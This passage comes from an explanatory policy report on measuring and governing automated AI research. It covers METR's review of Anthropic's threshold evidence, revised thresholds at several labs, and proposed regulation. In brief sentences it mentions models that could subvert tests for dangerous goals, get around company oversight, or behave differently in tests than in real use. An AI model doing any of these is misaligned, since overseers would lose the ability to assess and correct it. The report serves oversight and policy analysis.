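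METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why that answer was weak evidence. The most reassuring option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so all 16 could have chosen that option while thinking the risk was substantial. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

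Five of the 16 had originally chosen a higher option. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, which METR thought could pressure people to report a lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing response as negative. Anthropic also told staff on the survey form that it would use the results to decide whether it could rule out a dangerous level of capability.

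METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

METR also thought the survey asked about the wrong event, because AI progress could accelerate enormously without full automation. This could happen if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic also made a more direct check by plotting its models' improvement over time. It found roughly steady exponential progress over the previous year, but said it had low confidence in this result.

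### A new definition, and a threshold crossed

On its policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists new versions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. Cotra summarises the July version, under which Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

- The company observes, or expects, overall capability progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
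- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

This answered METR's objection about acceleration without full automation. But the new baseline could make the threshold harder to reach. If progress had averaged 1 point a month from 2018 to 2024 but sustained 1.5 points during its fastest period, the old wording would require 2 points a month and the new one 3. The words "or expects" make the threshold easier to reach, because the company no longer has to wait for a doubled pace to appear in its data.

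Anthropic's August report still estimated the speed-up at less than twofold, although the forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the company's own analysis showed capabilities growing faster than linearly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability.

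In November, METR judged that the mid-July models posed little risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early-warning threshold should be low enough that models cross it before the danger is great. Cotra went further, concluding from METR's other report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Cotra's case is strong on the second condition because METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and the policy requires only a plausible link. The first condition is harder to assess because METR's baseline included a slow period for Anthropic, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. A pace that doubles METR's baseline might therefore be less than double the policy's.

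Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's safety document, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the statements in the system card and to investors can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

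It is less clear what crossing the threshold changes. In February, Anthropic wrote that it would have to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. As models approached the threshold, it also hoped to strengthen its security against well-resourced attackers and make its tests for dangerous goals harder for a more capable model to subvert. The February report's section on automated research contains no commitment to slow down. If crossing the threshold leads mainly to more documentation, that can still be useful to outsiders, but it does little to limit the acceleration.

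### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Chan and colleagues also describe the limits that OpenAI and Google DeepMind set in their 2025 safety frameworks.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Capability progress at twice its fastest earlier sustained pace, plausibly because of AI | Pace of progress |
| OpenAI, "High" level | Help equal to a very capable mid-career research engineer for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Help for researchers |
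| Google DeepMind | A model that could significantly accelerate AI development | What a model could do |

OpenAI's threshold should be reached well before Anthropic's. Giving every researcher one good assistant would at most roughly double research labour. In Cotra's simple model, researchers would then discover better methods about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by even less.

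An earlier threshold gives people more time to respond, but OpenAI's may be difficult to measure because someone has to judge how productive today's researchers would be with 2024 tools. METR's second trial showed how hard such comparisons have become, and people also forget how long work used to take.

Google DeepMind's wording covers a model's potential, so it could apply before the company has used the model for research. The framework recommends strong security against theft for such models. But it sets no number for "significantly", so two evaluators could accept the same evidence and disagree about whether a model qualifies.

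### Why researchers distrust red lines

In a 2026 study by Field, Douglas and Krueger, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

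Anthropic's experience supports this. Whether AI can replace an entry-level researcher is a fairly concrete test, but AI can accelerate research without replacing one. A doubling in the pace of research is closer to the real concern, but a company could double its pace by catching up with competitors, or could have a self-sustaining feedback loop that had not yet produced a doubling. Vaguer wording would cover both cases but would let a company decide for itself whether it had crossed the threshold.

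METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so uncertain that the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Whether such evidence requires the company to act depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must act only once someone shows that progress has doubled, it could continue as before, but if it must show that progress has not doubled, it would have to respond.

Anthropic's February tests used the stricter rule, at least in principle, because they were meant to rule out a capability. Models have since made this harder, and Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic's admission that confidently ruling out its thresholds for AI research "is becoming increasingly difficult".

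It could take about eight months to confirm from index scores that the pace of progress has doubled, so a company that wants time to prepare for a doubling should respond to a smaller acceleration. It could also gain time by responding when a doubling is forecast, but outsiders can't easily check such forecasts.

A company may also change a threshold as its models approach it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote two thresholds before its August report. One, for AI that helps people develop new chemical or biological weapons, used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers only models that "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might significantly help these attackers, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a threshold is a weaker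 commitment if the company changes it as its models get close. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if companies reported whether a model would have crossed the old threshold.

### What governments can require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their most advanced models internally. These include the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, as Chan and colleagues explain. The law therefore partly covers research automation, although a description of a company's approach isn't a substitute for regular measurement. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to disclose how much computing power they used for training.

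Transformer argues that policymakers should begin by demanding more data on how far companies have automated their research. Experts disagree about how much faster fully automated research would be, and even the companies struggle to measure the effect of current tools. Better data would not resolve these disagreements immediately, but regulators need several years of it to recognise a change, so there is reason to start collecting it early even if no explosion is near.

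In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal-style size limits for new legislation, which would apply to a developer that passed both of these tests:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 calculations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These limits would spare small companies but could become outdated quickly. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 6 × 10^25 calculations to train in June 2026 would take about 10^25 a year later. A company could then match it without exceeding the limit, however much it spent on research. Anthropic recognises this problem and suggests that a limit based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

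### Tying the pace of development to measurements

Some proposals would use measurements to control how fast AI develops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Bodkin and colleagues describe his approach as setting capability checkpoints, levels at which development would be subject to conditions. They also describe a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and to require a delay before a company can use a new model for AI research.

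Checkpoints depend directly on what AI can do, but they give companies a reason to score badly. Companies usually benefit from high scores today, but if a high score meant a pause, a company would benefit from testing its model with poor instructions or too little computing power. Chan and colleagues expect a similar problem with reports on automation, because companies might understate their automation to avoid government intervention. Outside evaluators would therefore need enough access to test a model at its best themselves.

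A cap on computing power is easier to check in one respect, because chips are physical and use a lot of electricity. Deciding which experiments count toward the cap is harder. Making models more reliable can also make them more capable, and a company could label an experiment as safety research to keep it outside the cap. A fixed cap would also allow more progress each year as methods improved.

The delay slows the feedback loop. If a company takes three months to train a model and then immediately uses it to help develop the next, it could complete four cycles in a year. If each model had to wait another three months before helping with research, the company could complete only two. People and older models could still make progress during the wait, so development would slow by less than half, but each gain would take longer to contribute to the next.

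Inspectors could enforce the delay only if they knew which models a company's researchers were using. Lists of AI permissions and records of internal computing use would help, but they are among the data companies are least willing to share. Bodkin and colleagues add comprehension audits because none of the three measures would require anyone to understand the research that AI produces.

### Blind spots

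Monitoring that begins when a company releases a model can miss the systems that matter most to an intelligence explosion. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's best public model at the time. The company disclosed the model in its August risk report but did not plan to release it. Such a model could speed up research for months without appearing on a public leaderboard.

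Evaluations before release also rely heavily on the developer. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

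Companies have had even more control over other reviews. During METR's review of the February risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto and made no redactions, unlike in METR's November assessment. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. If agreements also prevent evaluators from mentioning reviews, outsiders cannot tell how many a company has blocked. For the February report, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been visible.

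In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he came to value Anthropic's reports because they revealed alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But his approval depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over the company, could check this by demanding an outside audit. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not asked for one.

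Even complete data may not describe a model accurately, because models can behave differently in tests than in real use.

A larger gap in monitoring is progress at other companies and in other countries. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and Anthropic's threshold applies only to its own progress. Another developer could double its pace of progress without triggering a warning, particularly if it had set no threshold and no law required it to report. Companies also define tasks, defects and AI contributions differently, so combining their figures could hide a real change or suggest one that didn't happen. To monitor the whole industry, governments would need to agree on common definitions and collect data from every major developer, including those in rival countries.
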